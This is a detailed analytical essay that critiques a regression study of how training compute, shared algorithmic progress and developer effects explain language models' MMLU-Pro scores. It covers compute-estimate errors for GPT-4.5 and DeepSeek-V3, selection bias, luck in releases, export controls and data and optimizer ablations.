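By the study's estimate, shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first period and the last. A developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times the compute of a typical late-2024 model to match its score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year. That is well below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, but within its wide uncertainty interval.

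However, all of the measured improvement had happened by the middle period. The date effect is 0.702 for that period and 0.692 for the last. Taken literally, these estimates imply that developers learned nothing new about using compute between early 2024 and early 2025.

A more likely explanation is that the study uses the leaderboard's dates, which are upload dates. If someone modified a Llama 2 model and uploaded it in December 2024, the regression would pair a 2024 date with a base model from 2023. Enough such uploads would hide real progress in the last period.

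Some of the 7.5-fold gain between the first two periods may also come from better test preparation. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and the gain appears at about the time, late 2023, when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had begun to benefit from practice at such tests. The two problems bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the published results don't show which has the larger effect.

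### Which developers stand out

The table gives each major developer's effect relative to the small developers. The intervals are new calculations from the published standard errors, with the slope held at 0.789.

| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor | 95% interval for the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 | 37 to 99 |
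| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 | 2.3 to 22 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 | 2.0 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 | 0.97 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

All ten estimates are positive, and for five developers the interval lies entirely above 1. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are statistically indistinguishable from the small developers, and Meta is a borderline case. For the three American closed-model developers, this is mostly because the estimates are so imprecise. OpenAI's interval includes both using compute five times less efficiently than a small developer and using it hundreds of times more efficiently.

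Much of that uncertainty probably comes from the slope. The leading closed models have thousands of times as much recorded compute as a typical small developer's model, so the regression must extrapolate far to predict what a small developer would have achieved at that scale. For a model with 3.6 orders of magnitude more compute, an error of 0.19 in the slope shifts the prediction by 0.69 log-odds, which equals OpenAI's entire standard error. Measuring the slope better would therefore help more than adding more OpenAI models.

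The intervals for Nvidia and Microsoft, however, are too narrow. Each has its own term in the regression, so its models' residuals average exactly zero. As a result, the standard errors, which are clustered by developer, omit the uncertainty from having only a few models from that developer. The spread of model effects implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 log-odds. With four models, the fewest that could qualify, that scatter alone would give a standard error of 0.25 instead of 0.07. Nvidia's interval would then run from about 14 to 270, much wider but still far above 1.

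Nvidia's advantage also seems to be confined to small models. Nvidia appears to be the reference developer in the separate regressions on the major developers' smaller and larger models. Among the larger models, every other developer scored between 2.0 and 2.8 log-odds above Nvidia, after accounting for compute and date. This doesn't prove that Nvidia is bad at training large models, because the regression may have included very few of them. But Nvidia ranks first in one regression and last in another, so it doesn't have a single efficiency that applies to models of every size.

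DeepSeek's place at the bottom of the table is also doubtful, because the study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is about 18 times too high, as explained earlier. If half of DeepSeek's models in the sample had the same error, correcting it would raise the company's factor from 2.3 to about 10, with the slope held fixed. The study's data file would show how many models are affected.

### Differences between models from the same developer

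Mertens and colleagues also compared the model effects of the ten major developers. Models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Each model effect is measured from its own developer's average, so differences between developers can't have produced this spread. This 41-fold spread is wider than the range of developer averages, which run from 2.3 for DeepSeek to 61 for Nvidia and Microsoft, a factor of 27. A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to the model's efficiency.

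The researchers suggest that the spread comes from experimentation, specialization and choices in fine-tuning. It also includes changes in a developer over time, because the equation has only one effect per developer for the whole two and a half years. If a company was mediocre in 2023 and excellent in 2025, its early models will have negative effects and its later models will have positive ones. The researchers say they had too few models per developer to estimate effects that change over time.

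Recorded features of a model can explain some of these differences. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, 2025) found that adding other design choices to a model's size and number of training tokens improved predictions of benchmark performance by 3% to 28%. One such choice was the share of code in the training data, where 15% to 25% balanced performance on language and programming tasks.

Errors in the compute estimates also add to the spread. If the model effects follow a bell curve, a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles implies a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude. Errors would account for about a fifth of that variance if the compute estimates were all accurate to within a factor of 3, and could account for nearly all of it if they were accurate only to within a factor of 10. Most of the major developers' models are open-weight, with published parameter and token counts,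 so much of the 41-fold spread is probably real.

### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own group, reports the study's best-known finding, that scale alone explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The underlying figures are 77% for Llama 2 70B, the highest-scoring model in the data's first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring in the last.

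To calculate such a share, the researchers add up the contributions of compute, date, developer and model, then divide the contribution of compute by the total. But the contribution of compute depends on where one starts counting, and a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. The published shares come out if a model with about 10¹⁸ FLOP counts as having no compute. Other starting points give different answers, as these new calculations from the published coefficients show:

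| Compute treated as zero | Share from scale, Llama 2 70B | Share from scale, GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 83% | 91% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 77% | 88% |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 69% | 85% |
| 10²² FLOP | 52% | 81% |

The share rises from the earlier model to the later one in every row, so the increase doesn't depend on the starting point. The percentages do depend on it, so "80% to 90% of performance" is meaningful only for a given choice of zero.

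The difference between two models is easier to interpret because the starting point cancels out. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 log-odds to compute, which is more than the whole gain. They attribute another 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to OpenAI's advantage over Meta. The model effect is −1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than predicted from its compute and developer, while Llama 2 70B did better.

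The result depends heavily on the compute estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. LifeArchitect's *Models Table* gives the model 5.4 trillion parameters, and at that size the estimate implies about 120 trillion training tokens. The table counts total parameters for mixture-of-experts models, and OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-4.5 is one. The notes in *GPT-4.5* describe GPT-4 as having over a trillion parameters, of which about 200 billion are active. If GPT-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses a similar share of its parameters, the compute estimate is at least five times too high.

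Evidence about chips also points to a much lower figure. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher at Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of the study's figure, would take at least 200,000 chips. That is at least twice as many as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used. The hardware estimate given earlier, about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is a twentieth of the study's figure.

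The next table repeats the decomposition with that estimate, and again with the slope and other coefficients from the study's regression on larger models. Only the first row corresponds to the published result, and the other rows are new calculations that leave the published coefficients unchanged.

| Compute for GPT-4.5 | Slope | From compute | Shared progress | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
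| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.79 | 2.92 | 0.69 | 0.27 | −1.34 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.79 | 1.88 | 0.69 | 0.27 | −0.30 |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.47 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.68 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.47 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.07 |

Compute is the largest contributor in every row, but its share of the gain falls from more than 100% to less than half. The odd result that GPT-4.5 was very inefficient also mostly disappears with the lower compute estimate. The published decomposition has a large negative model effect because it has to offset compute that OpenAI probably never used.

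### Starting from GPT-4 instead

Llama 2 70B was not the most capable model of the first period. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, well inside that period, but the study's data evidently don't include it there. Its omission affects the claim that frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold, which the researchers use to argue that scale matters far more than any other factor.

By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took about 25 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. Changing the starting model and the estimate for GPT-4.5 gives these growth factors, of which only the first is in the study:

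| First frontier model | GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | GPT-4.5 at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | about 5,000 | about 240 |
| GPT-4 | about 190 | about 10 |

The tenfold figure is the fairest comparison because both of its estimates come from training hardware. Given the uncertainty about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time, the true factor could be anywhere from 5 to 23. Guesses about model size also suggest a large increase. Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of up to 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and up to 4 or 5 trillion for GPT-4.5. If training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, compute grew by a factor of 5 to 8.

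At the study's slope, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 log-odds, compared with 2.9 for the published 5,000-fold increase. Calculating what share of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 came from compute would also require GPT-4's score on MMLU-Pro under the same test conditions. But the smaller increase removes the main reason for thinking that growth in compute must have overwhelmed everything else, because shared progress of 7.5-fold is nearly as large as a tenfold increase, though tiny compared with a 5,000-fold one.

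GPT-4.5 was also unusual in using so much compute. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Some of those were reasoning models, which the study excludes. Even so, the top leaderboard scores rose substantially in that time with far less growth in compute than the study describes.

### The comparison with DeepSeek-V3

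An appendix to the study replaces GPT-4.5 with DeepSeek-V3, whose parameter and token counts are public. This should make the test more reliable, but the four parts in the published table add up to 1.2 log-odds, while the total is listed as 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5. Neither number matches the gain calculated from the scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.2%, which is 1.84 log-odds above Llama 2 70B.

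The other problem is that the study inflates DeepSeek-V3's training compute, which it gives as 10^25.8 FLOP. Counting only the model's active parameters gives about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B instead of about 75 times. The last two columns below are new calculations using the coefficients of the main regression.

| Source of the gain (log-odds) | As published | Same compute, corrected arithmetic | Active parameters only |
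|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.47 |
| Shared progress | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Developer | −0.3 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Model | −0.7 | −0.10 | 0.94 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

With active parameters, compute's share of the gain falls from four-fifths to about a quarter. Shared progress contributes more than compute, and the largest contribution comes from whatever made DeepSeek-V3 better than the average DeepSeek model. A full rerun with corrected compute would move some of that 0.94 into DeepSeek's developer effect and change the slope. Compute probably still wouldn't be the largest contributor, because the slope would have to be roughly twice as steep for compute to explain even half of the gain.

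The frontier finding therefore depends on which model represents the frontier. OpenAI got a very high score from GPT-4.5 partly by using far more compute than Meta had used for Llama 2 70B. DeepSeek achieved most of the same improvement over Llama 2 70B with a small increase in compute.

### Small models that reach a modest score

Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute that any major developer's model had used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro. Google's Flan-UL2 passed that mark in January 2023 with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. This reduction alone should have lowered the score by about 1.4 log-odds, but shared progress added 0.7 and Nvidia's advantage over Google added 0.8. When the researchers included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold, though they don't report the details.

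The 50-fold figure is calculated from the two models' recorded compute, so it doesn't depend on the slope or on any estimate for a closed model. But it leaves out part of the compute used to make Minitron. Nvidia produced Minitron 4B by removing parameters from its own 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original into what remained. At 4 billion parameters, 10^21.4 FLOP covers only about 100 billion tokens of training, which would be very little for a model built from scratch. The result shows how little compute a developer needs to make a small model once it has a larger one, but it is weaker evidence of how much compute it would take to reach the same score from scratch.

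### What the robustness checks support

The main patterns held up under several changes to the equation. Replacing the three periods with separate quarters, or with a smooth monthly trend, barely changed the developer effects or the division of explained variance. With broad periods, a developer's effect could have reflected releasing its models late in each one. Giving IBM, Mistral or Tencent their own developer effects also made little difference. For models with token counts both with and without fine-tuning, the choice of count did not matter either.

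Another check was whether the slope changed over time. If newer methods worked better at larger scale, the slope would rise, and a single figure for shared progress would be misleading. The slope was 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third. The increases were well within the margin of error, so the data are consistent with either a constant slope or a moderate rise.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5 with 785 models. Shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, developer effects mattered somewhat more, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of model effects grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers deliberately targeted mathematics. Many open-weight models were given four worked examples before each problem, while the scores from Epoch AI, mostly for closed and larger models, came from tests with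 no examples. This mismatch probably makes the closed developers look less efficient than they are, but it doesn't affect the main results because MATH was only a secondary check.

Adding the ten reasoning models back did not change how the explained variance was divided. With them included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The data ended in March 2025, and leading developers have all since moved to reasoning models, so the frontier result describes an earlier way of building models.

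Most of the problems above come from how the study recorded compute, which none of these checks tests. The checks support the conclusions that rely on the whole sample: scores rise with compute, several major developers use it more efficiently than small ones, and models from the same developer vary widely. They give much weaker support to the frontier decomposition, which compares only two models at a time, so an error in one model's compute directly changes the result. The study's broader claim that no company or country can stay ahead without superior access to compute may still be true, but the factor of 5,000 is not good evidence for it.

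A rerun could fix most of this without new benchmark scores. It would count active parameters, estimate GPT-4.5's compute from hardware evidence, date each modified model by its base model, and cluster the standard errors by base model as well as by developer. Developers with many mixture-of-experts models, especially DeepSeek, are the most likely to move in the ranking.

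## Checking whether a residual reflects a developer's efficiency

An analyst can misread the residuals even after measuring capability well, estimating compute correctly and fitting a suitable curve. Least squares gives the effect of compute only if compute is uncorrelated with the factors that affect capability but are left out of the equation. But developers choose how large a training run to make, which methods to use at that size and which results to release, and each choice can make a developer look more or less efficient than it is.

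### How developers choose their compute

Before a large training run, developers usually test their methods on small ones. If the tests go well, a developer may spend more on the full run, or it may spend less because it expects to match its rivals anyway. In both cases compute depends on the quality of the methods, which no database records. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) works out how this dependence distorts estimates of shared progress.

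His example is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used 231 models to estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill adds a term for the differences between them. In a simplified version where only the amount of training data varies, his equation is

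ln(loss) = constant − β · (ln(D) + r · t + q)

where D is the number of training tokens, t is the date in years and r is the yearly rate of progress. The term q is the quality of a developer's methods relative to the average at that date, and β determines how quickly loss falls as data increases.

The analyst has no data on q and must leave it out. Let k be the average rise in q for each unit rise in ln(D) among models of the same date, and let g be the yearly growth in ln(D). Whitfill's results then simplify to

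estimated β = β · (1 + k)

estimated r = (r − k · g) / (1 + k)

If developers with more data also have better methods, k is positive. The estimated slope is then too steep, because it includes the effect of the better methods, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If k is negative, both errors reverse. The same reasoning applies to compute. Whitfill finds either sign plausible. Companies with strong data engineering may also have strong algorithms, which would make k positive. But if Anthropic's methods were good enough to beat xAI with a modest amount of data, Anthropic would have little reason to use more, which would make k negative.

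To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the real dates and data sizes from the 2024 paper. He set true progress at 45% a year and gave the models random differences in quality. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when quality and data size had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The formulas above give k of about 0.25 and −0.25 for these results. In the first case, a model with ten times as much data as another used it only about 1.8 times as efficiently, so fairly mild selection can cause a large error. Whitfill warns that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed quality varies.

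He also tentatively estimates the real error. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a β of around 0.37, while the 2024 paper's estimate is about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, a β nine times too small would make progress look about nine times too fast. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, wrote for Epoch AI that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

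Ho and colleagues explain the low slope differently in their 2024 paper. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann have similar slopes despite very different exponents, so the data can barely distinguish them. They also considered whether leaving out the floor on loss had caused the problem, but adding one hardly changed the exponents.

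Whitfill's formulas suggest that selection can't explain the whole difference. For β to fall from 0.37 to 0.04, k would have to be about −0.89, which means a model with ten times the data would use it about one-eighth as efficiently. With that k and the 2024 paper's estimate of r on the data side, roughly 0.9 a year, the second formula would give negative true progress if data sets grew by more than about 11% a year. In Whitfill's simulation, they more than doubled each year. Selection may still cause a large error in either direction, but that doesn't justify dividing published rates of progress by nine to correct for it.

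### What developer effects remove

Mertens and colleagues solve part of this problem by adding developer effects to their regression. If one company always has better methods and more compute than its rivals, its developer effect absorbs the constant advantage. The slope then depends on comparisons between the company's own larger and smaller models.

Developer effects don't remove selection among a company's own training runs. Suppose a company uses ten times as much compute whenever it has a recipe that is twice as efficient. A true slope of 0.61 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute would then appear as 0.79, the slope in the 809-model study. The better recipe would not produce a positive residual, because the fitted line would already predict the higher score.

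Developer effects are also of little use for the 687 models from outside the ten major developers. Mertens and colleagues group the other developers only by average compute, so a skilled small laboratory can share an effect with hobbyists.

One check is to compare the within-family slope described earlier with the slope across all models. Models in a family share a recipe, so the quality of their methods can't vary much with compute. The slope was 0.39 within the Llama families and 0.51 across all models. If selection and shared progress caused the whole difference, models with ten times the compute would have been about twice as efficient. Using the steeper slope, Ho and colleagues estimated progress of 3.5-fold a year (interval 2.6 to 4.8), which they consider an underestimate.

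The analyst should calculate every residual with both slopes. For a developer with a tenth of the sample's average compute, switching from the steeper to the shallower slope lowers the residual by about three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the switch changes the residual's sign, the data don't show whether the developer is more efficient than average.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

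Some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a developer's efficiency may depend on the size of the run. Suppose most developers gain 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute, but one uses a method that gains 12. If that developer matches the others at 10²⁴ FLOP, its residual will be +2 at 10²⁵ and +4 at 10²⁶. Its compute factor rises from 1 to 2.5 over that range, although its method never changes. A single developer effect would average these residuals over the training runs the developer happened to do.

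Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran the experiments behind the earlier comparison of transformers and LSTM networks for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, they implied that the LSTM would need 21.7 times as much compute as the modern transformer, but the measured ratio was 7.9.

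The researchers then trained three designs at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters: an LSTM, a transformer with early components, and a modern transformer. For each, they fitted

loss − floor = A · compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Because the transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. Moving from 3.4 to 2.5 takes an LSTM about 100 times as much compute.

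Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, and added estimates for other innovations. They got a total saving of 3,360-fold relative to the LSTM. The switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training data account for 88% of that saving on a log scale. In an earlier version, they extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP and put their combined share at 91%, which is the figure in MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*.

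The extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI notes that the earlier version's LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales. In a sensitivity test, Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%. The total saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two innovations provided most of the saving in every case, so that finding is better supported than the size of the total.

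These two innovations probably explain little of the difference between today's developers, since nearly all use transformers and know how to balance parameters and data. Newer methods could matter more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold saving in compute at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰, while Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant 2-fold saving. Another study found that filtering the training data helps small runs but eventually hurts large ones, so the advantage of filtering may shrink with compute.

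Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the slope over time, but their test could have missed a large one. The slope rose by 0.16 between the first period and the last, with a standard error of 0.19. It would have had to rise by about 0.38, or 59%, to be statistically significant. The modern transformer's exponent is 39% larger than the LSTM's, although that exponent describes loss rather than test scores. The test also assumes the slope changed equally for all developers.

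In the study, the slope is shallower for the major developers' larger models than for their smaller ones, which suggests the opposite pattern. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, although errors in the compute estimates could explain part of it. Developers with larger models also tended to have lower compute factors, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that repeated experiments may be easier at small scale.

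The practical check is to compare two developers only over a range of compute where both have models. If one has trained only at 10²⁴ FLOP and the other only at 10²⁶, ranking their efficiency requires assuming that they have the same slope. With enough models, the analyst can estimate a separate slope for each developer and report the compute factor at several levels of compute.

### Unreleased models and luck

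A regression includes only the models that developers release or researchers choose to record. When a paper described ten or more models, for example, Ho and colleagues prioritized the ones with the lowest loss in their 2024 data. If all developers discard failures at the same rate, the constant absorbs the effect and comparisons between them remain fair. But if one company can afford five attempts and another only one, the first will, on average, release a model that benefited more from luck.

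Mertens and colleagues attribute part of the 41-fold spread of model effects in the 809-model study to the "general uncertainty of training outcomes." The table uses that spread to estimate the average compute factor of the best of several equally good attempts, assuming luck causes either half or all of the variance.

| Attempts | Compute factor if half of the variance is luck | Compute factor if all of it is luck |
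|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 9.3 |

In the middle column, the apparent efficiency gain is always smaller than the increase in compute from the extra attempts. A developer that releases the best of three models looks 2.4 times as efficient but has used three times the recorded compute. Developers can stop a failing run early, so the wasted compute may be smaller.

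Release decisions can also flatten the slope. If companies release a model only when it reaches a certain score, large models will usually qualify, but small ones will qualify only if they turn out unusually well. The small models in the data will then have been luckier on average, which raises the low-compute end of the line and makes developers that train small models look more efficient than they are.

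Luck matters even more when an analyst notices a model because it lies far above the curve. If all the differences between models from the same developer were luck, the luckiest of 122 models would still look about 40 times as efficient as its developer's average. The usual correction is to shrink the residual:

expected lasting advantage = residual × (lasting variance / total variance)

A residual of 1.0 log-odds gives a compute factor of 18 at a slope of 0.79. If half of the residual variance is luck, the expected lasting advantage is 0.5 log-odds, and the compute factor falls to about 4.

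To check for luck, the analyst can estimate each developer's effect from models released before a certain date, then test whether that effect predicts the residuals of the developer's later models. The analyst should choose the date and the list of developers before looking at the results. If a developer's lead came from one lucky model, the lead should shrink among the later models.

### Export controls as a natural experiment

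Whitfill suggests looking for an event that changes how much compute developers have without changing the quality of their methods. Economists call this a natural experiment. American export controls are an obvious candidate, since Chinese developers didn't choose them. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024.

The analyst would measure how far Chinese and American developers moved apart after the controls:

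estimated slope = widening of the capability gap / widening of the gap in log₁₀(compute)

This works only if the controls changed compute by a known amount and affected capability in no other way. Both conditions are doubtful.

The amount is hard to measure because buyers can get around the controls. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that major Chinese companies still obtained restricted chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls provide no way to detect chips diverted through third countries, or to stop buyers from renting chips through cloud services or combining many weaker ones. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on public records, covers only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing performance, and the controls may have given owners more reason to be secretive, especially if they use smuggled chips.

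The other condition fails if scarcity makes developers more efficient. *Whack-a-Chip* describes Chinese laboratories using better training software to build leading models on the weaker chips that the rules allowed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the more general suggestion that researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because compute was growing so quickly. If compute were limited for a long time, researchers might instead look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

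Suppose the true slope is ten points per tenfold increase in compute, and the controls cut Chinese developers' relative compute to a quarter of its previous level. The capability gap should widen by six points. If scarcity also leads those developers to double their efficiency, the gap widens by only three points, and the analyst would estimate a slope of five, half the true value. A policymaker who wants to know the total effect of the controls could still use that estimate, but it would understate the effect of compute alone.

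Scarcity could also cause the opposite error. If the controls leave Chinese developers with less compute for experiments, they may discover fewer improvements, and the gap between the two countries will widen by more than the loss of training compute would explain. We can't tell from the gap alone which effect is larger.

A smaller and more sudden change in compute would make a better natural experiment. For example, a late chip delivery might force a developer to shorten a run after fixing the recipe, when it would have little time to respond with better methods. A study would need several such cases, with records of the planned and actual compute for each.

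### What a controlled comparison would need

The most reliable test would be to train models with two developers' full recipes (model design, training code, data and settings) under the same conditions. The experimenter can't just test the parts separately and multiply the results, because Gundlach and colleagues found overlap between improvements.

The experimenter would train models with both recipes at the same compute levels, so that compute no longer depends on the quality of the methods. Using several levels would show whether one recipe gains more from scale, and repeating runs at each level would show how much results vary by chance. The experimenter would also have to report every run, including failures, and test all the models the same way.

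A series at 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, with three runs of each recipe at every level, would take about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. The largest run would use less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest models of 2025, so conclusions about the frontier would still require extrapolation.

Both recipes would also need equally careful tuning. Gundlach and colleagues tested eight learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the parameters, at each of 11 model sizes. In another check, an LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with the recommended settings for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Without dropout, its loss was 5.9. According to the LSTM's fitted curve, achieving the same improvement by adding compute would take about eight times as much. An experimenter who tuned one recipe well and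 the other badly could therefore mistake the difference in tuning for a difference in efficiency.

Epoch AI would like to see larger experiments that also measure the gains from better data and post-training. The main obstacle for outsiders is that retraining even an open-weight model requires its data and code, which many developers keep private.

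## Algorithms, data, staff and copied outputs as explanations of the residual

A residual can't show why a developer's models score above the curve, because the regression contains no information about the developer's algorithms, data or staff, or about whose outputs the models trained on. To isolate one cause, a researcher has to run an ablation, an experiment that changes that cause and holds everything else fixed.

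The American company Reflection describes its procedure in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers its first open-weight model. The researchers train a baseline recipe at several sizes and fit a curve to the results, loss = a · C^b + c, where C is training compute and b is negative. They then retrain with one change, such as a new data filter, and calculate how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the new loss, L. Dividing that by the compute they actually used gives

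compute factor = (1/C) · ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

This means the same as the compute factor of a residual, except that the two recipes differ in only one way. Reflection ignores changes of less than 5%, because chance differences between runs can produce them.

In one of these ablations, a better method of grading web pages had a compute factor of 1.35. If b is −0.093, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for a modern transformer, the loss above the floor fell by 2.8%. If a capability index rises ten points per tenfold increase in compute, a factor of 1.35 adds 1.3 points. A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would need about eight such improvements to make up the difference, and more if their effects overlapped.

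### Algorithms: cheaper training and cheaper use

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published a method that clearly saves training compute by changing the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. The usual optimizer, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, evens out the adjustment across the directions of a whole parameter matrix. Moonshot adapted Muon to larger models, and its paper *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reports that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the compute. That is a compute factor of 1.9, or 2.8 index points.

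DeepSeek's best-known method, multi-head latent attention, mostly makes models cheaper to use. A model generating text stores information about every earlier token to avoid recomputing it, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. DeepSeek's method compresses this information, and the company reported that DeepSeek-V2 needed 93% less memory for it than an earlier DeepSeek model. This lets each chip serve more users, but it doesn't raise the model's score or reduce the parameters and tokens from which an analyst calculates training compute. DeepSeek also reported a 42.5% lower training cost per token, but that figure compares two whole models, and the newer one had also switched to a mixture-of-experts design.

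News reports often don't distinguish between these savings. The analyst whom Osmonbekov quoted said that Chinese laboratories had reduced the computation needed for attention by an order of magnitude. If attention makes up a fifth of all the arithmetic in training, a tenfold reduction lowers the total by 18%, a compute factor of only 1.2. Even this gain wouldn't appear in most regressions, because the rule of six operations per parameter per token omits the comparisons between tokens.

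Methods that get more operations per second from the same chips, such as DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic, don't produce a residual either. They matter a great deal to a company short of chips, but a regression on FLOP records the gain as more compute, not as better use of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, makes a similar distinction and warns that treating these gains as algorithmic progress can count them twice.

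Lower inference costs can still help training indirectly, because they let a developer run more attempts in reinforcement learning. If the analyst records only pre-training compute, the benefit of those extra attempts will look like efficiency.

Publication also limits how long an algorithm can explain a developer's advantage, because its benefit becomes shared progress once rivals adopt it. This happened with reasoning techniques, and Reflection's mixture-of-experts design largely follows DeepSeek's. The 2026 essay suggests that mixture-of-experts designs, including DeepSeek's refinements, cut the compute needed about threefold, but a saving that every developer has doesn't change their ranking.

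### Data: how much of progress comes from better text

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he describes as almost identical to Meta's Llama 2 in architecture and training setup but far better on benchmarks. He attributes the difference to a larger data set aimed much more closely at the skills that people test. As evidence of spending on data, he cites Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell expert-written training material and each had about $1 billion in revenue, mostly from large AI laboratories.

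Millidge says that his view comes from experience in the field and that he doesn't offer detailed evidence. He proposes testing it by training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe separately on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute for each run. The four runs would show how much the newer recipe and the newer data each contribute alone, and whether new data helps a new recipe more than an old one.

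Published ablations on data have mostly tested smaller changes. *FLUX* (2026) compares its data pipeline with DCLM, a widely used open data set, on models with about 3 billion parameters, and reports the same average benchmark score with 34% less compute. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) tests a method that uses a small model's internal activity to choose texts suited to particular tasks. The last column of the table below converts each result at a rate of ten points per tenfold increase in compute.

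| Change | Compared with | Compute factor | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection's grading of web pages | DCLM's grading | 1.35 | 1.3 |
| FLUX pipeline | DCLM data | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Selection by neuron activity | Several other selection methods | 1.27 to 2.42 | 1.0 to 3.8 |
| Muon optimizer | AdamW optimizer | 1.9 | 2.8 |

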